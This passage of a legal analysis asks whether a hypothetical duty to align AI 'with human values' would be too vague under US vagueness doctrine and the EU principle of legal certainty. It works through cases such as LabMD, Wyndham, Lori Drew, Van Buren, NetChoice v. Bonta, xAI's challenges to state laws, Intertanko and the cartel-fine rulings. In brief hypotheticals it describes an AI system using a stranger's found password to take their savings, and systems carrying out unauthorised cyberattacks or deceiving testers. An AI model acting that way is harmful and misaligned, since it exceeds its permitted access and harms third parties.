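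Tjoflat imagined how such a contempt hearing would go for LabMD. The FTC complains that the company's security programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The order doesn't mention x, so the judge can't tell from its text which expert is right, and the FTC can't meet its burden of proof. If the judge orders LabMD to add x anyway, he has changed the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. The FTC might then return to ask for y and later z, and the judge would in effect be running the company.

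Experts also disagree in ordinary negligence trials, and juries choose between them. Negligence law is still enforceable, because the jury's job is to decide what reasonable care required. The Eleventh Circuit objected to leaving that question open after the trial. It suggested that an FTC order would have been enforceable if it had told LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs.

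A regulator enforcing the sample clause would run into the same problem even if the clause survived a vagueness challenge. Suppose it won a case against the developer whose system stole a stranger's savings to pay for a flight. An order to "align the system with human values" would be even less specific than the one in *LabMD*, so the regulator would have to order something like "the system must not log in with a password that its user didn't supply". To write that, it would need to know which technical change would fix the problem, and the order would look much like a process duty.

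### Drew, Van Buren and rules written by someone else

In 2008, a federal jury in California convicted Lori Drew of a crime for breaking a website's terms of service. According to the indictment, Drew, who lived in Missouri, and others had created a MySpace profile in 2006 for a fictitious 16-year-old boy and used it to flirt with Megan Meier, a 13-year-old who had been a classmate of Drew's daughter. They later sent Megan a cruel message in the boy's name, and she killed herself the same day.

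Prosecutors charged Drew under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally using a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised. Although nobody had hacked MySpace, prosecutors argued that the site authorised only people who followed its terms, and that Drew had broken them by creating a false profile and using a boy's photograph without his permission. The jury convicted her of the misdemeanour version of the offence but acquitted her of the felony charges, which also required her to have used the site to inflict emotional distress.

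Judge George Wu threw out the conviction in *United States v. Lori Drew* (Central District of California, 2009). He held that the law would be too vague if any deliberate breach of a website's terms were enough for a conviction. He did accept that a website's owner can set conditions for using it, and that breaking them could count as unauthorised access.

Part of the problem was notice, because people who break a contract might expect a lawsuit but not a prosecution. The Act didn't specify whether every breach made access unauthorised or only some did, and MySpace's terms banned everything from criminal activity to covering up banner advertisements. MySpace could also change its terms at any time and decide "in the sole discretion of MySpace.com" what content it prohibited, so a private company would in effect be deciding what counted as a crime.

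Wu gave more weight to arbitrary enforcement. The prosecutors' theory would have made criminals of a lonely person who lied about his height on MySpace, a student who posted candid photos of classmates, and a parent who asked neighbours to buy Girl Scout cookies. Megan had also broken the terms, which required users to be at least 14. Prosecutors could have charged any of them. The intent requirement didn't limit whom they could charge, because people usually write their profiles and post their photos on purpose. Wu thought the felony version was different because it also required the person to be furthering a crime or a civil wrong.

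The ruling has limited reach because it came from a single trial judge, whose decisions don't bind other courts. The Digital Media Law Project's *Judge Issues Opinion Overturning Lori Drew's Conviction* also notes that it dealt only with the misdemeanour. But it is a useful warning for anyone who would define "aligned" in the sample clause as "complying with the developer's own published policy". The developer would have much better notice than a MySpace user because it would have written the policy itself. However, a private document would still determine what was illegal, and if every small departure from it counted, a regulator could choose almost any developer to punish. Developers could also protect themselves by promising less in their policies.

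The Supreme Court narrowed the same Act twelve years later in a case about Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. He took money to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction.

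The Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three in June 2021. According to SCOTUSblog's page on *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer, such as files or databases, that are off-limits to him. Using a permitted database for a forbidden purpose doesn't exceed authorised access. *Supreme Court Narrows Reach of Federal Computer-Fraud Law* describes this as a "gates-up-or-down" approach, in which a person either may enter that part of the system or may not. The three dissenters thought that ordinary property law principles supported the conviction.

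In *Van Buren*, the Court interpreted the Act and didn't hold that it was vague, but the majority's concerns resembled Wu's. According to Oyez's summary of the case, the majority warned that the government's reading would criminalise a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity" and make liability arbitrary. The Court could avoid this by reading the Act more narrowly, so that liability depended on whether a particular file was closed to a particular person. The phrase "aligned with human values" has no equally concrete meaning for a court to adopt.

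### How "reasonable" and "unfair" became workable

The legal meaning of "unfair" was once much closer to "aligned with human values" than it is today. In 1964 the FTC said that, in deciding whether a practice was unfair, it would consider whether the practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it caused substantial injury. In 1978 it tried to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly because it considered such advertising immoral. Congress was so displeased that it refused to fund the agency, which closed for several days.

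In 1980 the FTC told two senators that it would stop treating immorality as a separate ground for calling a practice unfair. It also said it would look for public policy in formal sources such as statutes and court decisions, not in "the general sense of the national values". Congress wrote the injury test into the statute in 1994. So the duty that survived in *Wyndham* was a ban on causing certain kinds of harm.

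Negligence law gave "reasonable" much of its meaning. Judge Tjoflat concluded that the FTC had taken its standard in *LabMD* from negligence law, although the commissioners hadn't named a source. Judges have long asked whether a careful person would have taken a precaution, given the danger and the cost. This comparison is especially useful when a precaution is cheap. A company that leaves a default password in place saves almost nothing and puts every customer at risk, so it can hardly claim that the standard was too uncertain to apply.

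Earlier enforcement supplied examples. The FTC had published four or five complaints about unfair data security before hackers first attacked Wyndham. One of them, against CardSystems Solutions in 2006, listed failures very similar to those it later alleged against Wyndham, as Ambro showed by setting the two complaints side by side:

| The FTC's complaint against CardSystems | The FTC's complaint against Wyndham |
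|---|---|
| Stored personal information in a vulnerable format for up to 30 days | Let hotels store card details in readable text |
| Didn't use strong passwords | Let a hotel's system keep its default password |
| Didn't limit access between its computers and the internet with readily available measures | Didn't use measures such as firewalls to limit access between hotels, its own network and the internet |
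| Didn't do enough to detect intruders or investigate | Didn't take reasonable steps to detect intruders or investigate |

Wyndham objected that no court had ruled on these complaints. Ambro replied that they still helped a company see that the FTC might consider similar security unfair. He found the settlements less useful, since they admitted no liability and mostly set out what the settling company had to do in future. He also doubted whether it was fair to expect businesses in 2008 to read either kind of document. At the hearing, the FTC couldn't give an example of telling the public to consult them. But Wyndham hadn't claimed to be unaware of them, so this doubt didn't affect the result.

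The FTC had also published a guidebook for businesses in 2007. It recommended firewalls, strong passwords and prompt software updates, and suggested encrypting sensitive data, but didn't state that the law required any particular measure. In *LabMD*, the commissioners similarly treated the risk assessment requirements in federal health privacy rules as a useful benchmark, and a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a helpful framework, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Overrules LabMD Dismissal, Finds Unfair Data Security Practices*.

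Industry practice helped clarify the standard because companies had already settled on many of the same protections. The FTC could accuse Wyndham of ignoring "readily available" measures because any business could buy a firewall. Wyndham told customers in its privacy policy that it used "industry standard practices", including encryption and firewalls. The court wasn't asked to rule on whether this policy was deceptive, but a company that advertises such protections can't easily argue that it didn't know the standard.

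### Which of these exist for alignment?

Comparing costs and benefits would work for some cases of misalignment. If a developer could cheaply stop its system from using passwords it finds in shared folders, a court could weigh the cost of the fix against the money that strangers might lose. The assisted dying answer is harder because one regulator might count an accurate, sympathetic reply as a benefit to the user, and another might count it as the injury. They would have to agree on that before they could compare costs and benefits, and the phrase "human values" doesn't settle it. The FTC had a similar problem in 1978, when it was still relying on morality.

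None of the American and European laws described so far imposes a general duty to align AI, so developers have no complaints or settlements under such a duty to learn from. A regulator might not need many, since four or five were enough to help in *Wyndham*. But those complaints were useful because they described particular failures, such as default passwords. A series of complaints that only called systems "misaligned" would give the next developer little guidance.

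Real incidents could also give developers some notice, as the break-ins did for Wyndham. A developer whose system had already carried out two unauthorised cyberattacks would find it hard to claim that a third was a surprise. Incidents would give much less notice about the assisted dying answer.

Guidance is easier to produce. An agency could publish a checklist for AI developers, as the FTC did for data security. The checklist could advise them to limit a system's access to accounts and keep records of what it does. The minimum requirements planned under the FRONTIER Act could serve a similar purpose. But an agency that used a guidebook to decide which human values AI should follow would be making the kind of basic policy choice that, under *Grayned*, legislatures should make themselves.

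Developers also share some practices, including training systems on people's ratings and testing them before release. A court could ask why a developer skipped a test that its competitors ran. It would learn much less from comparing what the systems are trained to do, because companies mostly decide that for themselves. AI developers may disagree about whether a system should refuse a request at all, whereas hotel chains with different firewalls are all trying to keep thieves out.

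Courts could apply far more of this experience to a duty of care than to the sample clause, because "reasonable steps" against "serious harm" calls for the kind of judgment they already make in negligence cases. But the AI company xAI has since argued that the phrase "reasonable care" in a Colorado AI law is too vague.

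## What did US courts decide in 2026 about vague wording in technology and AI laws?

Two rulings from March 2026 are probably the best recent evidence of how US judges would treat a broadly worded duty on AI developers, although neither concerned a duty to align AI. In one, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law on children's privacy because it found terms such as "well-being" too vague. In the other, xAI had challenged a California law on AI training data, partly for vagueness, and a trial judge refused to block it.

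### California's design code for children

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. It applies to online services that children under 18 are likely to use, and its stated purpose is to protect their "privacy, safety, and well-being". NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, before the Act took effect. A trial judge blocked the whole Act, and the state appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

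On 12 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that block but kept it for five provisions. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) found that these provisions probably failed because they relied on terms the Act didn't define.

| Subject | What the provision banned | Disputed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | Using a child's personal information in a way the business knows, or has reason to know, is harmful | "materially detrimental" to a child's health or "well-being" |
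| Profiling | Profiling children by default, unless the business has safeguards and either needs the profile for the service or has a compelling reason | "best interests of children" |
| Collection | Collecting, selling, sharing or keeping information the service doesn't need, without a compelling reason | "best interests of children" |
| Reuse | Using a child's information for a new purpose, without a compelling reason | "best interests of children" |
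| Dark patterns | Using manipulative design to make children give up information or privacy, or do something harmful | "materially detrimental" to the child's health or "well-being" |

A business that broke the Act could owe up to $2,500 per affected child if it was negligent and up to $7,500 per child if it acted intentionally. For a service with a million child users, one negligent design decision could in theory cost $2.5 billion. The Act originally gave businesses 90 days to fix a violation after a warning, but the courts had already blocked this grace period in 2024 because the text tied it to a requirement to assess risks to children that probably violated the right to free speech. A business that misjudged what "well-being" meant could therefore have faced a lawsuit without a chance to correct its mistake.

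### Lost sleep and hurt feelings

California argued that "materially detrimental" and "well-being" have plain meanings and together cover any meaningful harm to a child's physical state, mental state, or overall health and happiness. Its lawyers gave examples of violations, such as using a child's information to connect the child with a sexual abuser, or to recommend tobacco, alcohol or gambling.

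Smith thought these examples were extreme. He was more concerned about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, which might or might not count as material harm. Suppose a video service uses a ten-year-old's viewing history to choose the next cartoon, and the child goes to bed half an hour late. One official might consider that a material harm to the child's well-being, while another might not. The Act gave the officials and the video service no way to tell who was right.

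California's examples showed that the Act clearly prohibited some conduct, such as introducing children to abusers. But as in *Johnson*, a few obvious violations didn't settle the other cases. Most businesses need guidance on less obvious questions, such as whether they can recommend another cartoon.

The provisions also referred to harm to "a child", in the singular. Smith accepted NetChoice's argument that this made subjective enforcement especially likely, because a business might be liable if a single user suffered a harm that a regulator called material. In *Coates*, "annoying" was vague because nobody knew whose sensitivity mattered. California's Act seemed to judge harm by the most sensitive child, and a service with millions of young users can't know in advance how each will react.

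California pointed out that the Act defined "dark pattern" as an interface with the substantial effect of impairing a user's autonomy or choice. Smith replied that the definition didn't help a business tell which harms counted. A designer might know that a flashing "keep watching" button is a dark pattern and still not know whether the resulting loss of sleep is material.

### A family-law standard for millions of users

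"Best interests of children" looked more promising because California's courts already decide custody disputes, guardianships and some juvenile cases by asking what is in "the best interests of the child." The state argued that judges had therefore given the phrase a settled meaning, which can save broad words under *Connally*.

Smith accepted that the standard is clear enough in family law, but he didn't think its meaning carried over to data privacy. In a custody dispute, the judge has evidence about one child. The judge might learn that a nine-year-old has close friends at school, her mother has found a job in another city and her father works nights, and then decide where she should live. California's courts avoid fixed rules in these cases because the right answer depends heavily on the facts.

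A business covered by the Act had to decide in advance, without that kind of evidence, what was best for every child who might use its service. An app that stores children's locations could help one parent find a lost child, but it could also help a violent parent find a child who has fled. A family judge could treat the two children differently, which a business can't do when it chooses one default setting for everybody.

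Borrowing a familiar legal phrase may not make a vague AI law clear, because the phrase's clarity may depend on the procedure in which judges use it. "Reasonable" is easier to carry over to AI law, since courts already apply it to companies that make one product for many people, such as car manufacturers.

### Knowing the facts without knowing the standard

The ban on harmful use and part of the ban on dark patterns applied only if a business knew, or had "reason to know", that its conduct was materially detrimental. California argued that this requirement solved the vagueness problem because a business only had to act on what it already knew and didn't have to investigate whether a design would harm children.

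Smith agreed that a knowledge requirement can make a law less vague, as in *Hoffman Estates*, but he distinguished the Act from laws that require knowledge of something definite. For example, a person who possesses pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, can be guilty if he has "reasonable cause to believe" that someone will use it to make illegal drugs. Making illegal drugs is a definite event, so the person's guilt depends on the facts he knew about it.

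Under California's Act, it was unclear what a business had to know. A video service might have excellent data showing that automatic playback reduces the average ten-year-old's sleep by 20 minutes, and still be unable to tell whether that loss was "materially detrimental". An AI developer barred from "knowingly" releasing a system that was not aligned with human values would have a similar problem. It could know exactly how its system answers questions about assisted dying without knowing whether those answers are aligned.

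### How much the ruling settles

The Ninth Circuit decided only that NetChoice was likely to win on these provisions. It issued no final judgment and sent the case back to the trial court, which also had to reconsider whether the rest of the Act could stand without the 90-day warning period. A court considering an alignment duty could treat this case as different because it concerned children's data, and because Smith repeated the Supreme Court's statement in *Fox* that courts must apply the vagueness doctrine rigorously when speech is involved.

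Smith didn't explain how much the stricter standard affected the result. Most of his reasoning would make sense without it, since a business would find it just as hard to judge whether lost sleep is "material" if no speech were at stake. The Act also regulated businesses and carried civil penalties, two features that usually make courts more tolerant of vague wording.

The ruling is harder to reconcile with *Wyndham*, in which another appeals court accepted a ban on unfair practices that cause "substantial injury". "Substantial" doesn't seem any more precise than "material", but stolen money is easier to measure than harm to a child's well-being. The federal law also required companies to compare the injury with the benefits of the practice, and the FTC had already published complaints about similar security failures. The harm provisions in California's Act required no such comparison, and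 the Act had no enforcement record because it had never taken full effect.

The trial judge found, however, that NetChoice was unlikely to win a vagueness challenge to another provision of the same Act, which required businesses to estimate the ages of child users with a "reasonable level of certainty", taking into account the risks from their data practices. She blocked the provision on free speech grounds, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that block because there was too little evidence about how the provision would work. A business could also avoid estimating ages by giving every user the protections meant for children. The sample clause offers a developer no similar safe option, because the developer would have to know which values count as "human values" before it could choose a cautious setting.

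### xAI and the meaning of "dataset"

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025 over Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). This law requires developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop them. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. This is a process duty.

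xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that even this was too vague. The law doesn't define "dataset", which might mean each individual collection that a developer downloads or a broad category such as public information on the internet. xAI also couldn't tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages, or whether it could answer the question about intellectual property with a simple yes or no. The list of topics is not exhaustive, so a developer that covered all 12 might still have left something out. And the law refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used to develop it, which xAI considered a much larger category.

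On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in central California, refused xAI's request to block the state's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint with apparent ease. He added that under Ninth Circuit precedent, a list of criteria isn't vague merely because it is incomplete. Courts might eventually have to decide whether the law covers systems a developer licenses from someone else, but xAI hadn't alleged that it had any such systems.

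Bernal found the record "insufficiently developed" to show that xAI was likely to win on vagueness, according to the order as quoted in *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). Bernal left open whether AB 2013 was clear enough, so xAI could try again with better evidence, such as proof that several developers had read "high-level summary" in completely different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have published disclosures under the law, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports the law. These disclosures are some evidence against xAI's claim because they show that developers could attempt to comply, but they don't prove that the developers understood exactly what the law required.

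Some news coverage made the order sound better for xAI than it was. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quoted Bernal's remark that the company had a "distinct possibility" of winning, without saying which claim he meant. Nathan and colleagues make clear that he meant only xAI's free speech argument. Bernal rejected the request partly because the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

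A developer's use of the word "alignment" is much weaker evidence that it knows what the law requires than its use of the word "dataset". A state could still try to defend an alignment duty in the way Bernal defended "dataset", since AI companies write constantly about "alignment" and clearly know the word. But engineers mostly agree about what "dataset" refers to, even if they disagree about where one dataset ends and the next begins, while two companies can both call their systems "aligned" and train them to give opposite answers about assisted dying.

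xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard its arguments on 18 November 2026. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California can enforce the law in the meantime.

### Colorado and Minnesota

xAI also brought a case that raised the clarity of a duty of care more directly. Colorado's SB 24-205, which the legislature passed in 2024, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, and argued that "reasonable care" was too vague. The US Justice Department separately argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That is an objection to how a law treats different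 groups of people, and it would apply even if every word were clear.

The court stayed *xAI v. Weiser* in April 2026 before ruling on vagueness, so the case is not evidence either way on whether "reasonable care" is too vague for an AI law. Under the reasoning in *Wyndham*, Colorado would have had a fairly good defence, because discrimination law gives judges many examples of the harm that developers had to prevent. xAI could have replied that nobody had yet established what a careful developer does to stop an AI system from discriminating, though hotel companies could have said something similar about data security in its early years.

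Courts can also refuse to block a law for reasons unrelated to its wording. Minnesota banned AI products that create fake nude images of real people, and xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. A federal judge refused to block the ban on 4 September. According to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the judge found that the harm to the public from blocking the law outweighed the harm to xAI. The company had also waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue, which suggested that it didn't fear serious harm.

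To get a preliminary injunction, a company normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that an injunction would be fair and in the public interest. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, California contested little besides the first requirement, so the vague wording largely decided the outcome. A state defending an alignment duty would probably contest the other requirements more strongly. It could argue that AI systems had already carried out cyberattacks and that the public needed protection during the lawsuit.

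### When a law on AI is a law on speech

A developer challenging the sample clause would benefit if a court treated it as a law about speech, because the court would then demand clearer wording, as *Fox* requires. The court could also strike down the clause under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, even if its meaning were clear.

Much depends on the kind of speech involved. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three tests for laws that force companies to publish information:

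| Test | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law regulates speech because of its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law regulates commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, after a 1985 Supreme Court case | The law requires factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome |

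Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but most survive *Zauderer* review, the most lenient test. Bernal applied the intermediate test to AB 2013. He reasoned that the disclosures it requires were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI products, but he hesitated to use *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had applied it mainly to misleading advertising.

On appeal, xAI argued that satisfying "consumer curiosity" was not a good enough reason to force it to speak (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief taking the opposite view. The institute wants courts to apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit's ruling will matter for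 the process duty drafted earlier, because that duty would require developers to publish their test results.

But publishing a test result is different from publishing an opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. In 2019, the same court had upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about radio waves from phones carried in a pocket. A developer that reports how often its system deceived testers is mostly stating a fact, but having to declare whether the system is "aligned with human values" forces it to take a position on a contested moral question.

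### Are a model's answers protected speech?

The sample clause would regulate a system's actions and output, as well as what its developer publishes. US courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects an AI model's answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the chatbot's output was speech.

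The argument for protecting AI answers under the First Amendment starts with the people who read them. A terminally ill person who asks about assisted dying would lose information and ideas if the government made the system refuse. Developers also decide in advance what their systems will discuss and in what tone, much as a magazine's editor decides what to print without writing every article. A regulator that called one answer on assisted dying "aligned" and another "misaligned" would be choosing between viewpoints, which the First Amendment is supposed to prevent.

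The argument against protection is that nobody at the company wrote the answer or necessarily agrees with it. Unlike an editor, who can read an article before printing it, a developer often can't predict what its system will write. A false statement about a drug's dosage might therefore look more like a product defect than an opinion. This argument is stronger for unintended errors than for answers that follow a policy the developer chose.

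Many things that AI systems do are not speech in any ordinary sense. The system that found a stranger's password and spent the stranger's savings sent text to a bank's computer, but so does a human thief who uses online banking. A state could forbid such theft without taking sides in any debate. The speech argument is strongest where "human values" is vaguest, such as when a system answers a question about assisted dying. People disagree about that subject, and the answer consists entirely of words and ideas.

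### Does training count as speech?

A legislature might try to avoid the problem by regulating how developers train their systems. xAI has already objected to a mild version of this. It argued that AB 2013 was an indirect attempt to influence the viewpoints in Grok's answers, because a model's answers depend on its training data. A developer might remove data that California considered too biased to avoid disclosing it. xAI relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court warned states not to interfere with private speech to achieve their own idea of ideological balance.

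Bernal rejected this reading of AB 2013. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and he found nothing in the law's text to suggest an attempt to influence models' output. California could not defend the sample clause the same way, because the clause's whole purpose is to influence the output and behaviour of AI systems.

Supporters of regulation could still argue that training is a manufacturing process. A state can require a carmaker to test its brakes, and on this view it can require a developer to train a system not to steal passwords. The comparison works less well when the training determines how the system discusses religion or politics, because the developer is then deciding what the system will say by choosing which answers to reward. A court might reasonably treat the two kinds of training differently, even though a developer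 could do both at once with the same methods.

In a separate opinion in *Moody*, which Smith quotes, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that courts should examine how a regulated activity actually functions before deciding whether it is expression. That would be difficult for AI because the same model can write poems, move money and repair software. A developer challenging the sample clause on speech grounds would therefore have to show how much of this activity the clause restricts and how much of that restriction is unconstitutional. NetChoice lost two of its speech challenges to California's Act because it failed to produce comparable evidence about the websites the Act covers.

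NetChoice didn't need that evidence to win on vagueness, because the problem was in the law's text. A developer could likewise point to the words "human values" and ask the court what they require. Its challenge would be stronger if it also persuaded the court that at least some of a model's answers are speech, because the state would then have to show that the phrase meets the stricter standard of clarity.

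## What does the EU principle of legal certainty require of a law?

A developer could challenge an EU law on AI under legal certainty, a general principle of EU law, but not under the American void-for-vagueness doctrine. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained the principle in *Intertanko v Secretary of State for Transport* (2008), a case about pollution from ships. Rules must be clear and precise so that people can "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are" and act accordingly. The Court applies this more strictly to rules that can cost people money.

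A rule can fail completely if people have no way to learn what it requires. In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, for carrying tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU had listed the items banned from aircraft cabins in an annex that it never published. In *Heinrich* (2009), the Court of Justice held that the annex couldn't bind passengers.

A published duty to align AI wouldn't have that defect. A developer would have to argue that it couldn't tell from the wording what the duty required, and companies that make this kind of argument have mostly lost. The Court of Justice has accepted laws that leave a good deal unclear, even though the word "unequivocally" suggests a demanding test.

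### The stricter rule for crimes

Criminal law has its own version of the principle, which the Court of Justice in *Intertanko* called a specific expression of legal certainty. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing anyone for something that wasn't a crime when they did it, and Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights repeats the ban. European courts read both articles as also requiring *lex certa*, meaning the law must clearly define an offence and its penalty beforehand.

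The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU institution, interprets the Convention and hears complaints against the 46 countries that have joined it. The Court of Justice interprets the Charter. The official explanation of Article 49, reproduced on the website Judging the Charter, gives the right the same meaning and scope as the Convention right, so the Court of Justice follows the Strasbourg court's test closely. It has also applied that test to fines on companies that fixed prices, although whether a particular fine counts as criminal is a separate question.

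### The foreseeability test

The Strasbourg court developed its test in a case about the *Sunday Times*. In the 1970s, English courts stopped the newspaper from publishing an article on thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, because families were still pursuing claims against the company that sold it. The courts treated the article as contempt of court, an offence that English judges had developed without a statute.

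In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the Strasbourg court held that people must be able to foresee the consequences of their actions to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances, with legal advice if necessary. It didn't require certainty, because a rigid law couldn't keep up with changing circumstances. The newspaper had received enough warning, but it won the case because the ban on its article restricted free expression more than was necessary.

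The Strasbourg court applied similar reasoning in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) to a criminal law that relied on a value judgment. Greece had convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, of proselytism after he talked about religion with a woman in her home. The offence covered attempts to intrude on someone's religious beliefs, for example by exploiting their inexperience or naivety. People could easily disagree about when a conversation becomes an intrusion. The court found no violation of Article 7, because many published decisions showed how Greek courts applied the definition, but it found that the conviction violated his freedom of religion.

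In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager challenged his conviction for selling products that only pharmacies could sell, including vitamin C. He argued that the legal definition of a medicinal product was too imprecise, and French courts had disagreed about some of these goods. The Strasbourg court accepted that a definition can have grey areas if it is clear in the large majority of cases. It found that the manager, as a professional who could take legal advice, should have known that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

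These rulings give legislators a lot of room, but they relied on sources of guidance that the sample clause lacks. Kokkinakis could look up earlier convictions, and the supermarket manager's lawyer could read the decisions of France's highest court.

In *Cantoni*, the law also had to be clear in most cases. If the risk of prosecution had been enough on its own, the vaguest laws would be the easiest to defend, since everyone they cover runs some risk. A court would therefore have to decide whether "aligned with human values" is clear in most of the situations that an AI system meets. That is hard to estimate, because a system may answer millions of questions about spelling for every one about assisted dying, but the regulator is unlikely to bring cases about spelling.

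### A list of 32 crimes

The Court of Justice has allowed very loose wording in an EU law where another law supplied the definition. The European arrest warrant lets a court in one EU country order the arrest of a suspect in another. Under the older extradition system, a country could usually refuse to hand over someone whose conduct wasn't a crime under its own law. The 2002 EU law on the warrant removed this check for 32 categories of crime, if the maximum sentence for the offence in the issuing country was at least three years in prison.

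Some of the categories, such as murder, are familiar crimes. Others include "computer-related crime", "racism and xenophobia", "swindling" and "sabotage", and the EU law defined none of them. A Belgian association, Advocaten voor de Wereld, argued that these were vague categories of undesirable behaviour and that judges in different countries would apply them differently.

In *Advocaten voor de Wereld* (2007), the Court of Justice upheld the list because it didn't create any crimes. If Spain issued a warrant for sabotage, Spanish law would define the crime and set the penalty, and would have to do so clearly enough. The list only determined whether Belgium could check that the act was also a crime under Belgian law before handing the suspect over. The Court answered the objection that judges would apply the categories differently by saying that the EU hadn't tried to make national criminal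 laws the same.

This answer was less satisfactory for the suspect, who could still be detained while a Belgian judge decided whether an accusation fitted an undefined category. But it shows that the function of a vague phrase matters. The EU could probably include "misalignment" in a list of subjects on which national regulators must cooperate, as long as each country's law defined the offence. The sample clause is different because no other law defines what it requires.

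### "Serious negligence" at sea

A directive is an EU law that tells member states what their own laws must achieve. In 2005, the EU adopted one that required them to penalise ships' discharges of oil and other pollutants if somebody caused the discharge "with intent, recklessly or by serious negligence". The directive didn't define these terms.

Shipping organisations representing much of the industry challenged the directive in an English court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. They said that a ship's crew couldn't know from the term "serious negligence" how strict the rule was. According to Steamship Mutual, a marine insurer, the industry worried that courts would infer serious fault from serious pollution. A captain could then be convicted for a small mistake because it caused a large oil slick.

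In *Intertanko*, the Court of Justice upheld the directive for several reasons. Negligence can occur in so many situations that no legislature could list them in advance. Every member state's legal system already used the concept to mean an unintentional breach of a duty of care, and many treated "serious" negligence as an obvious breach. Each member state also still had to write the offence into its own law, where it could define the term more fully.

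The Court then defined serious negligence as a "patent breach" of a duty of care that the person should and could have met, given their knowledge, abilities and individual situation. This partly answered the industry's worry, because it makes liability depend on how the captain behaved. A captain who ignores an alarm for an hour could be seriously negligent even if little oil escapes, but a large spill shouldn't make a careful captain seriously negligent if the hull cracked without warning.

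Most of this reasoning would support the invented duty of care for AI developers. European judges know how to assess whether a company took reasonable steps, and they could consider a developer's expertise. A legislature defending the sample clause could use only the first reason, that nobody can list every situation in advance. No member state has a body of law on whether a machine is "aligned with human values", so the Court would have no shared concept on which to base a definition.

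### Fines without a fixed amount

Methionine is an amino acid that farmers add mainly to poultry feed. According to *Degussa AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2006), the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that the German company Degussa and other producers had fixed the price of methionine from 1986 to 1999. It found that they had met more than 25 times to agree on targets and check one another's sales. The Commission fined Degussa €118,125,000. The EU's lower court reduced the fine but rejected most of Degussa's case.

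Degussa complained that it couldn't have predicted such a fine. The regulation let the Commission fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover and required it to consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted. For a large company, the possible fines ranged into the hundreds of millions of euros. Agence Europe (2008) reported that the Court of Justice dismissed Degussa's appeal in *Evonik Degussa GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (2008), confirming that the Commission's method of setting fines didn't deprive companies of legal certainty.

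The lower court explained the reasoning in another cartel case, *Jungbunzlauer AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2006). Drawing on the Strasbourg court's rulings, it held that a law can give officials discretion if it defines the scope of that discretion and how they must use it clearly enough to protect people from arbitrary treatment. In a 2010 cartel case brought by the building materials company Lafarge, the European Court of Justice found that objective criteria limited the Commission's discretion. A sensible company could therefore foresee how the Commission would calculate a fine and roughly how large it would be, though not the exact sum.

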